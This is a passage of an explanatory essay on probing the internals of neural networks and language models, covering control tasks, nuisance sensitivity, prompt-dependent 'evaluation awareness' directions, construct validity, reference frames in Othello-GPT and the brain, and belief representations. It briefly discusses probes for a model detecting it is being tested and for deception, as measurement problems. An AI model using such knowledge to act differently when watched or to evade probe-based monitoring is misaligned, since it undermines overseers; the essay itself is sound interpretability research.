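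Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks give better scores to probes that memorise poorly, although memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its method, which uses a trained prompt in place of a classifier, reached 74 per cent on the control task. The activations can help with random labels, because a probe has to read the word from them before it can recall the label.

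A better control would be as hard as the real task. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) built one using a model trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data showed the grid before and after each program ran, but never the states in between. They trained probes to predict those states, then trained the same kinds of probe to predict the states that would result if the commands had different meanings, for example if "turn right" turned the robot left. A probe that computed the states itself should predict both sets equally well.

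All the probes did better with the real meanings than with the control, so the model had contributed something. Comparing accuracy alone would be misleading, because the advantage over the control followed a different pattern. An MLP with two hidden layers was about 58 per cent accurate on states after one to five or eleven to fifteen commands, and about 51 per cent on states after six to ten. But its advantage over the control was only about 7 points in the first case, compared with 15 in the second, which resembles the model's training on programs of six to ten commands. Linear probes showed the smallest advantages throughout, so here the more expressive probes revealed more of what the model had learned.

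Control labels have to be chosen carefully. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers that the model DeepSeek-R1 would give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was 32 per cent accurate, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 88 per cent. The attention probe reached only 28 per cent when trained on random labels. This low score is not reassuring if every question had its own random label, because no probe, however powerful, could then have predicted the labels of new questions. Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because the same words appear again in the test.

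### Scores that follow a nuisance

A linear probe with high selectivity can still measure the wrong thing. A nuisance is a property other than the target that the probe's score may also follow, and the model may encode it just as clearly as the target. AUROC can't detect this, as the earlier example of French texts and food illustrated. Klein puts the point in general form, with a target T and a nuisance N that are each 0 or 1, and two scores:

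s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, the scores are:

| T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but if N changes and T stays the same, only s₂ moves, here by 0.5.

A probe can depend even more strongly on the nuisance and still have a high AUROC if the target and the nuisance usually occur together. Suppose α is 1.5, so the nuisance has more weight in the score than the target, and N matches T in 90 per cent of the texts in each class. The score now ranks a pair wrongly only if the positive text lacks the nuisance and the negative text has it. That happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.99.

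Klein tested how much real probes depend on nuisances, using four pairs of target and nuisance in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each pair and model, Klein compared 70 linear probes that differed in layer and training method. In the main training sets, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90 per cent of texts.

The test was to edit a text so that only the nuisance changed. For restaurant reviews, people had already written versions with a different opinion of the food and the same opinion of the service. For the other pairs a language model made the edits, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a surgeon's biography, or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Klein used an edit only if two language models judged that it had left the target unchanged. There were also placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. The measure was:

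nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only N changes / average gap in score between the two target classes

A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target does. For s₂ with α = 0.5, the value is 0.5 on texts where T and N are unrelated. The table shows the range of values among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

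| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On Qwen, changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score more than half of the way from one service class to the other for every one of these probes. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so most of this shift was not a general reaction to editing. More accurate probes weren't reliably less sensitive to the food edits. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

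Checking that the probe responded to its target would not have helped. Every service probe with near-best accuracy reacted strongly to edited comments about the service, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, whether or not it also reacted to comments about the food.

In the product reviews, the probe's sensitivity to nuisances came from correlations in its own training data. Negation is about twice as common in ordinary negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is equally common in both. If probes picked up nuisances from the way people normally write, negation should have had the larger effect. But when the training sets tied each nuisance to sentiment equally strongly, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

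### What better training and selection can repair

If that is the cause, training on texts in which the target and the nuisance are unrelated should help. Doing so removed most of the average shift for three of the four pairs, leaving it within 0.08 of zero. It worked less well for the restaurant reviews, where the average shift on Qwen still reached 0.28 for some probes. Individual scores on Qwen typically moved by about a quarter of the gap, but increases and decreases partly cancelled out in the average.

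This is probably because the two opinions have similar directions in the activations. The cosine between them was 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. A probe along the service direction will therefore tend to respond to opinions about food as well, even when those opinions don't help predict its training labels.

Researchers usually choose the probe with the highest AUROC on development data, which they set aside for such decisions. Klein also tried choosing probes by their AUROC on only the texts where the target and the nuisance disagree. In the example with α = 1.5, all the positive texts in this group score 1 and all the negative ones score 1.5, so the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.

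On Qwen, this rule lowered the sensitivity of the chosen service probe from 0.69 to 0.54, and to 0.34 when the candidates included probes that Klein had trained after removing the nuisance's direction from the activations. For surgeons and nurses, sensitivity fell from 0.22 to 0.13 and then to 0.03. The average drop in overall AUROC was never more than 0.012.

These improvements are easy to make, but they need nuisance labels and enough texts that have one property but not the other. If there are no such texts, a problem known as aliasing, the second AUROC can't be computed. The rule can't be the only criterion, because a score of −N would rank such texts perfectly. It also doesn't protect against a nuisance the researcher hasn't thought of.

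The edits are imperfect too. Only 41 per cent of the food edits passed both judges. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12 to 22 per cent as broken text or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. Bad edits are unlikely to explain the large food effect, because it appeared under every filter Klein tried, but small differences between the negation probes may not mean much.

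### A direction that depends on the prompt

Researchers can also build a probe without fitting its weights. They average the activations for each of two sets of prompts and use the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. To look for evaluation awareness, they compare prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) investigates how much the wording of these prompts matters.

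Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting ordinary use, then put the same tasks inside each of the 36 combinations. Two directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two built from different wordings were about 68 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.37), so they were related but far from identical.

The wording also changed whether the score rose or fell with model size. Noël scored every direction on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With one wording, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94. When Noël changed only the wording for ordinary use, the correlation became −0.02 with one alternative and −0.82 with another. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the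 score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within this range.

Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models themselves. Much more came from the fact that different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël calculates how reliably a study can compare models with a standard formula:

reliability = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₚ/k + Vₘᵢ/n + Vᵣ/(kn))

Vₘ is the variance between models, Vₘₚ is the variance from models reacting differently to different prompt wordings, Vₘᵢ is the same for test items, and Vᵣ is the remaining variance. The study uses k wordings and n sets of items. With one of each, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.8 is the conventional target. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, while unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021 because adding items doesn't reduce the contribution of Vₘₚ.

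Four models are too few to estimate such figures precisely. The numbers differed in two other model families, though reliability remained well below 0.8. The differences between directions are better supported, since Noël measured them in ten models from four families.

Noël also ran a control similar to random labels. One of the earlier studies had built its direction from pairs of prompts, and Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive one. The resulting directions should contain nothing about evaluation, yet their average scores reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published ones. The score takes the best result from any layer and ignores whether the ranking is reversed, so even a meaningless direction gets many chances to do well. The two groups of test prompts are also easy to tell apart by wording and format alone. The models may still have evaluation awareness,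 but these results show that a score from a single wording is a poor way to compare them.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure personality. They use the term "construct" for a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives openness to experience as an example, and treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. For a probe, the construct is the concept it is named for.

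Evidence for construct validity comes in several forms. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, which Noël failed to find when only the wording changed. Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't follow things that should be irrelevant, which Klein's edits test directly. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), which examines a direction for how good or bad an outcome is, adds nomological validity, meaning that the measure relates to other quantities as the construct predicts. For example, a direction that represents expected reward should respond before the reward arrives and reflect how much reward is still to come.

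Discriminant tests check only for the nuisances that researchers have listed, which is why Klein regards passing them as necessary evidence but not proof of validity. The list is fairly easy to write for restaurant reviews but much harder for deception, where a probe might follow the subject of the conversation, the role the model is playing or telltale words in the text. Researchers also have few examples in which they can change one of these and be sure that the deception has stayed the same.

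## How can a probe fail because its labels use the wrong reference frame?

A probe can miss information that a network encodes clearly if the researcher's labels use the wrong reference frame. A reference frame is what a brain or network encodes a property relative to. For example, a cup on the left for one person at a table is on the right for someone sitting opposite. Neuroscientists met this problem early because eye movements change an object's position relative to the eye.

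### Eye-centred and head-centred position

Suppose a lamp stands 20 degrees to the right of where a person's nose points. If the person's eyes point 15 degrees to the right, the lamp is 5 degrees to the right of their gaze. If the eyes then turn to 10 degrees left, it is 30 degrees to the right of their gaze, although neither the lamp nor the head has moved. In general:

position relative to the head = position relative to the gaze + direction of the eyes in the head

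The retina moves with the eye, so visual signals start out eye-centred. An eye-centred neuron might respond most to objects 10 degrees to the right of the gaze. That location is 10 degrees to the right of the nose when the eyes point straight ahead, and 20 degrees when they turn 10 degrees to the right. A head-centred neuron would respond most to objects 10 degrees to the right of the nose in both cases.

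An experimenter can't tell these two neurons apart while the eyes stay still. Sajad, Sadeh and Crawford (2020), in *Spatiotemporal transformations for gaze control*, describe the usual solution. Experimenters hold an animal's head still, have the animal look at several points, and check whether the location that the neuron responds to most strongly moves with the eyes. This test can't separate a head-centred neuron from a body-centred one, because the head never moves relative to the body.

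Some neurons fit neither description. When the eyes turn by 10 degrees, the location they respond to most strongly might move by 5. Sajad and colleagues call the reference frames of such neurons intermediate and describe them as weighted mixtures of two standard frames. Chang (2013), in *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions*, lists reports of intermediate frames from several areas of the parietal cortex and from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.

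### Gain fields

Many neurons keep an eye-centred preference but respond more or less strongly depending on where the eyes point. Neuroscientists call this a gain field. In a simulation by Chang, a neuron's response to a target at the centre of gaze rises by one spike per second for every degree the eyes turn right. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* (Lehky, Sereno and Sereno, 2016) cites gain fields in areas from V1 to the hippocampus.

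Gain fields let the brain recover a target's head-centred position from eye-centred neurons. For example, neuron A might respond only to targets right of the gaze, and neuron B only to targets left of it. When the eyes point right, A would respond less strongly and B more strongly.

| Eyes | Target relative to gaze | Target relative to head | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 10° left | 20° left | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
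| 10° left | 10° right | Straight ahead | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10° right | 10° left | Straight ahead | 0 | 30 | −30 | 30 |
| 10° right | 10° right | 20° right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If A and B are the two neurons' responses, the sign of A − B shows which side of the gaze the target is on, an eye-centred property. Their sum is above 20 only when the target is straight ahead of the head, a head-centred property. A linear decoder would therefore succeed with either eye-centred or head-centred labels, even though neither neuron is head-centred.

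A linear decoder needs the gain fields to tell whether a target is straight ahead. Suppose instead that one neuron signalled only which side of the gaze the target was on, and another only whether the eyes pointed left or right. The target would be straight ahead when the two directions were opposite, so "straight ahead" would be an XOR of the two signals, which a linear decoder can't compute.

Real populations are much larger and can support more readouts. Lehky and colleagues describe a neural network by Zipser and Andersen that used gain fields to compute head-centred positions, and note that gaze direction can also be decoded from such a population. *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* describes another network, by Deneve and Pouget, that directed movements towards locations on an object. All its neurons had eye-centred response fields, and none encoded position relative to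 the object. A decoder may therefore be able to read a population in several reference frames, including ones that none of its individual neurons uses.

### A frame that changed with attention

Using fMRI, one group of researchers found that responses in the human motion area MT followed a stimulus's position on the screen, while another found that they followed its position relative to the gaze. Crespi, Biagi and colleagues (2011), in *Spatiotopic Coding of BOLD Signal in Human Visual Cortex*, suspected that attention explained the difference, because only the second group had given people a demanding task at the point they were looking at.

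To test this, the experimenters had people look at the centre of the screen or at a point 8 degrees to either side, while moving dots appeared at one of four screen positions. When people had nothing else to do, MT's responses followed the dots' position on the screen. When the same people had to detect brief drops in the contrast of the point they were looking at, MT's responses followed the dots' position relative to the gaze. V1's responses followed the dots' position relative to the gaze in both conditions.

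Crespi and colleagues scanned only three new people and reanalysed data from three earlier participants. In their simulations, noisy or very broad eye-centred tuning could not consistently produce results that looked like screen-centred tuning. They don't know how attention produces the change. If attention does produce it, a decoder trained on screen positions in the relaxed condition could fail during the task even though MT still carries information about where the dots are.

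A change of task can alter the reference frame of some neurons more than others. *Perisaccadic Updating of Visual Representations and Attentional States* cites parietal neurons in monkeys that are usually eye-centred but can become hand-centred when the animal has to grasp something. In *Distinct spatial coordinate of visual and vestibular heading signals*, the visual frame of neurons in two other areas was about the same whether monkeys watched passively or judged which way they were heading. A researcher using a decoder in a new task therefore has to measure the frame again.

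### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used for language models on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network, Othello-GPT, was never given the board state and only had to predict a legal next move. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

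Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained another copy of the network. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02 per cent. They suspected that the network was tracking the state of the board, so they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

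Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4 per cent at the best layer, compared with 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. Small non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network and about 25 per cent on the untrained one, so the probes' own computation doesn't explain their success on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

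In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The table shows the best accuracy they found at any layer.

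| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Predicting each square's most common colour at that point in a game, without using any activations, was 61.8 per cent accurate.

The "mine" and "yours" frame suits Othello-GPT's task because the network predicts moves for both players. If every disc on the board changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's, so a network that encodes discs relative to the current player can use the same rules on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that copy information only from the current player's moves, and others that copy it only from the opponent's.

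### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network used this information, Nanda and colleagues changed one square at a time in its activations:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square, and α sets the size of the push. They applied the push at every layer and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted one error for each illegal move among the top predictions and one for each legal move missing from them.

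| Change to the board | No intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These are average errors per position over 1,000 test cases. After the push, the network predicted moves almost exactly as if the board had changed, which is good evidence that it uses the information.

Li and colleagues used a more complicated method, adjusting the activation in small steps until the non-linear probe's output changed to a different colour. This changed a disc's owner about as well as the simpler intervention did, even though the probe had learned the wrong frame. In any single position, the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white also changes whether it is "mine" or "yours". The success of those edits therefore couldn't show which frame the network used. The simpler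 intervention is more informative because the same "mine" direction works on both players' turns, making a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is to move.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later used the same frame in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from simple rules about the latest move and which squares were "mine", "yours" or "empty". The rules worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. This shows that the frame is useful for describing those neurons, though other frames might be too.

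The model's representation of the board may also have more structure than a list of directions shows. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from one set of vectors for the squares and another for the labels. Their probe was also 99 per cent accurate, with little more than half as many weights. They could also recover the ordinary linear probes' directions from it, so the direction for "this square is mine" may combine separate representations of the square and its owner.

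### Why the failed probe still scored 75 per cent

The probe could probably recognise empty squares but had to guess the colour of the occupied ones. This explains its 75 per cent accuracy better than the idea that the network roughly represented the whole board.

Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. Once someone plays on a square, it stays occupied, so the network only has to record which moves have been made. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the attention heads of the first layer.

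In Li and colleagues' data, about 53 per cent of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the remaining 47 per cent would be right about half of the time on those:

0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.765

The linear probes for colour were 75 per cent accurate in one study and almost 80 per cent in the other, both close to this figure. Some squares are more often one colour than the other at a given point in the game, which could account for a few extra percentage points. Reporting the accuracy for occupied squares separately would have shown how poorly the probes distinguished the colours.

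### Deriving the failure

For an occupied square, let:

- m = +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours"
- p = +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's
- c = +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white

Then c = m·p, as the four possible cases show.

| Turn | Owner | p | m | c = m·p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
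| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose the network encodes m along a direction u and p along a direction v, so that the activation is h = m·u + p·v. Suppose also that m and p are independent, and that each is +1 half of the time. Writing E for an average over positions, E[m], E[p] and E[c] are all 0. Since m² and p² are always 1, the covariances with colour are:

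cov(m, c) = E[m·m·p] = E[p] = 0

cov(p, c) = E[p·m·p] = E[m] = 0

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of m and p plus a constant, so its covariance with colour is also 0, whatever the weights. This means the average activation is the same for black and white discs. Logistic regression, a standard way to train linear probes, therefore minimises its loss by setting every weight to zero and guessing. A carefully placed threshold could get three of the four cases right, as with any XOR, but logistic regression would not find it.

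In positions where Black is to move, p is always +1, so c = m, and a probe that reads the direction u recovers the colour perfectly. When White is to move, c = −m, and the same probe gets every colour wrong.

The failed probe was evidence that Othello-GPT kept no separate linear record of absolute colour, because the probe should have found one if it existed. It was a mistake to infer that the network had no linear representation of the board at all.

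### Splitting the data by the suspected frame

The derivation suggests a test that researchers can use whenever they suspect that a probe's labels depend on a frame. They split the examples by the frame variable, train a probe on one part, and test it on both. For colours on occupied squares in the idealised case above, the AUROC would be:

| Training positions | Test positions | If the network encodes "mine" and "yours" | If it encodes nothing about who owns the disc |
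|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black's turns | Black's turns | 1 | 0.5 |
| Black's turns | White's turns | 0 | 0.5 |

The two possibilities look the same when all the positions are pooled, but they are easy to distinguish after the split. The most informative result is the AUROC of 0, which means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. The probe has therefore picked up the information, but in the wrong reference frame.

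Nanda also tried this split on Othello-GPT. Linear probes for colour were nearly perfect when trained only on one player's turns. They also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once "black" and "white" were swapped, and the probes trained on each player's turns had nearly opposite weights.

If the frame variable is unbalanced, the failure is only partial and harder to recognise. For example, if Black is to move in 70 per cent of the examples, the covariance between m and c is 0.4, so the probe learns to read m. It is right on all of Black's turns and wrong on all of White's, so its accuracy is 70 per cent. This looks like a weak or noisy representation, although the network encodes the owner of every disc perfectly.

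A probe's success on one part of the data doesn't show which reference frame the network uses. On Black's turns, for example, "black" and "mine" apply to exactly the same discs. To distinguish the two frames, a researcher has to relabel the examples and train a single probe on both players' turns, as Nanda and colleagues did.

A researcher who splits the data by dozens of variables may find a small group where the probe succeeds by chance or by relying on a confound found only in that group, so they need to test that split on new data. If no split helps, the network may still encode the property in a frame that nobody has thought of.

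### A successful probe can have the wrong frame too

The non-linear probe for colour was 98.7 per cent accurate on a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours". The probe could presumably compute a disc's colour by combining its owner with whose turn it was. Neuroscientists have shown in a simulation with numbers that even a linear method can succeed across two different coding schemes.

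The researchers wrote every number from 0 to 99,999 both as five decimal digits and as 17 binary digits. The binary digits stood in for brain activity, and the decimal digits were the features a researcher might think the brain encodes. A linear model learned to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones, using 90 per cent of the numbers. For each of the remaining 10,000, the researchers compared the predicted binary pattern with the true patterns of all the test numbers. On average, the correct pattern matched the prediction better than about 70 per cent of the others did; chance would be 50 per cent.

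This happens because binary and decimal digits are related. For example, the highest binary digit, which stands for 65,536, is always 1 when the first of the five decimal digits is 7 or more, and always 0 when that digit is 5 or less. A linear model can use this to help predict the decimal digit, even though binary numerals don't contain decimal digits.

The prediction was far from perfect, and if another coding scheme had scored much better, that would have been a reason to prefer it. In Othello-GPT, equally simple probes scored 75 per cent with the labels "black" and "white" and 99.6 per cent with "mine" and "yours", which is strong evidence for the second frame. A single good score, with no other frame to compare it with, would be much weaker evidence.

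### Whose belief?

Chang applies the idea of a reference frame beyond space to social behaviour, where neurons can encode a reward relative to who receives it. In monkeys, many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to rewards for the monkey itself. In the anterior cingulate gyrus, some neurons respond to rewards for another monkey, and others respond to rewards for either monkey.

For language models, the label "true" can mean true in the world, true according to a character, or the answer that the prompt prescribes. Similarly, "this is a test" differs from "I am being tested". *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) investigated whether a model keeps a character's beliefs apart from the facts of a story. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in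 one version but not in the other.

| Noor sees the swap | Statement about the pitcher | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, the last column is the product of the first and third. Colour in Othello has the same structure. An ordinary linear probe for Noor's beliefs would fail on a model that linearly encoded only the facts of the story and whether she saw the swap.

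Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true in the story. When predicting Noor's beliefs, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate on held-out stories.

We would expect a probe for Noor's beliefs to perform at chance on a head that encodes only the facts. If the researchers split that head's data by whether Noor saw the swap, a probe trained on one part should succeed on that part and give reversed answers on the other. Neither the facts nor whether Noor saw the swap predicts her beliefs on its own, so the heads with high accuracy must carry some information about the combination of the two.

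The researchers then pushed the model's activations while it answered questions about the characters' beliefs. Pushing along the direction for "the character believes this" had almost no effect. Pushing along a different direction, for statements that the character believes but that are false in the story, raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 per cent. Random pushes left it at 33 per cent.

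This shows that the direction affects the answers, but it may work partly by making the model more likely to choose whichever answer is false. On Mistral, accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent, though partly because more answers were unusable. On a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent on false beliefs but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true beliefs. The share of stories for which DeepSeek answered both versions correctly hardly changed, from 37 to 38 per cent. On Mistral that share rose from 31 to 58 per cent, which is better evidence that the model tracked beliefs more accurately.

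According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), follow-up work found that these representations improve with model size. It also found that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant prompt details, while representations of the facts are more stable.

More recent experiments suggest that a model may not store "Anna believes the cup is blue" as a single quantity. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. They looked for small parts of the activation that changed the answer when copied from one prompt to another. One part held the colour. Copying it changed answers about the real cup almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so it did not indicate whether the colour was the cup's real one or the one Anna believed it to be.

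Another part, at the point where the model reads the question, determined which view the answer came from. Copying this part from another prompt could switch the answer from the believed colour to the real one without bringing over the other prompt's colour. The pattern appeared in three families of models, though the prompts followed only a few templates. A probe trained on the part that holds the colour might therefore detect "blue" easily but fail to detect "Anna believes it is blue", even in a model that answers questions about Anna correctly.

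The frame can also be mixed, as it is in some neurons. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used truth probes to score claims now known to be false. The figure would have believed some of these claims, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and rejected others on similar topics. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures raised the scores of the claims they would have believed by only 0.05. But the role still affected the probe, since it lowered scores more for claims the figure would have rejected than for claims the figure would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how well a statement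 fits its context.

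## When is a failed probe evidence that a concept is absent?

Monkeys recognise faces using small areas of cortex called face patches. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI scans of these patches with recordings from single neurons in the same species. Classifiers could decode which way a face was turned from the scans, and the neurons also encoded this. The classifiers could not decode whose face it was, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain encoded identity very strongly. In a patch called AL, neurons encode both viewpoint and identity, but the classifiers could decode only viewpoint.

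Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak clustering of neurons that respond to the same person. Each voxel therefore mixes neurons with different preferences, which largely average out.

A researcher with only the scans might well have trusted them, because the same method had just decoded viewpoint from the same patch. That success showed that the scanner and classifier worked, but not that they could detect a property with a different spatial layout.

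### Memories that reappear after a flash

Some neuroscientists think that the brain can also hold information without ongoing activity that a decoder could read. In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) while 19 people remembered the tilts of two gratings. The participants knew which grating they would be tested on first. A classifier could decode that grating's tilt until the end of the period analysed, but it could no longer decode the other's after about half a second. Participants could still answer questions about the second grating later, so they had not forgotten it.

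During the delay, the researchers flashed a bright image unrelated to the task. The brain's response to this "ping" contained information about both tilts. Wolff and colleagues compare the method to sonar, where the pulse is always the same, so differences in the echo come from whatever it hits. They suggest that the brain stored the unattended tilt in temporary changes to the connections between neurons. Such changes would alter the response to the next input without producing a signal of their own, which is why researchers call this kind of memory "activity-silent".

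Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the recordings and found that the unattended memory had not been silent, because they could decode it before the flash from the strength of the alpha rhythm (brain waves of about 8 to 12 cycles per second). The original analysis had looked for it in the raw voltage. When they pooled all the trials, the voltage result came close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and the tilt was clearly decodable from voltage in the sessions where decoding had worked best early in the delay. On this account, the flash made an existing signal easier to read, perhaps by reducing the variation between trials. A *Correction* (2022) withdrew the paper's claim that the flash had an effect only in those sessions but left the other results in place.

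Reduced noise is probably only part of the explanation. In *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) flashed patterns that either matched the remembered grating in fineness or did not. Decoding was better with matching flashes, even though they reduced the variation between trials no more than the others did. The flash therefore seems to interact with the memory itself, but it could do so whether the memory is active or silent.

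*Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) reports a better candidate for a silent memory. People saw two colours and then learned which one they would have to report. A classifier could not decode the other colour from the alpha rhythm or the voltage just before a flash, but it could afterwards. However, the evidence that the memory was silent is again a decoder's failure, and a more sensitive decoder might succeed.

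The same result casts doubt on another negative finding. In an earlier experiment, Wolff and colleagues told people they could forget one of the gratings, and even the flash did not reveal its tilt. The researchers concluded that the brain had erased the memory. But the unneeded colour in Kandemir and colleagues' experiment did reappear, and it also biased people's reports of the other colour. LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle (2014), in *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory*, describe similar behavioural evidence that items people no longer needed still slowed some of their responses five seconds later.

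Whether a probe fails can also depend on the task. Many studies decoded remembered images from the visual cortex but not from the frontal or parietal cortex, and some researchers took this as evidence that memories of images are kept only in sensory areas. Lee and Baker (2016), in *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory*, cite studies that succeeded in those other areas with different stimuli. In their own experiment, people remembered either what an object looked like or what kind of object it was. The object's identity could be decoded from visual areas only when people remembered its appearance, and from the prefrontal cortex only when they remembered its category. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would have wrongly concluded that one of the two regions doesn't hold information about remembered objects.

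### Why a probe on a language model can fail

A language model's activations are recorded exactly, so measurement error can't explain a failed probe. One possible cause is labels in the wrong reference frame, as with Othello-GPT, and there are at least five others.

**The researcher may probe the wrong layer or token position.** A model might compute a property in a middle layer and transform it so much by the last one that a probe there can't detect it. Token position matters even more because most language models process text from left to right. An activation therefore contains nothing about later tokens except what the model can predict from earlier ones. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, confirmed this on 1,000 pairs of prompts that differed only after a certain point. The activations Sion compared before that point were identical to the last bit, so no probe could have told the prompts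 apart there.

A probe on the last token can also miss information stored at an earlier token, where attention heads can retrieve it if a later question requires it. Facts that the model has learned are stored in its weights, and many of them affect the activations only when the text brings them up. In both cases, asking the model a relevant question before recording the activations may help the probe detect the information, much as the flash helped in the memory experiments.

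**The probe may be the wrong kind.** A linear probe cannot detect the XOR of two features, or separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other weekdays when the model represents the days as points arranged in a circle.

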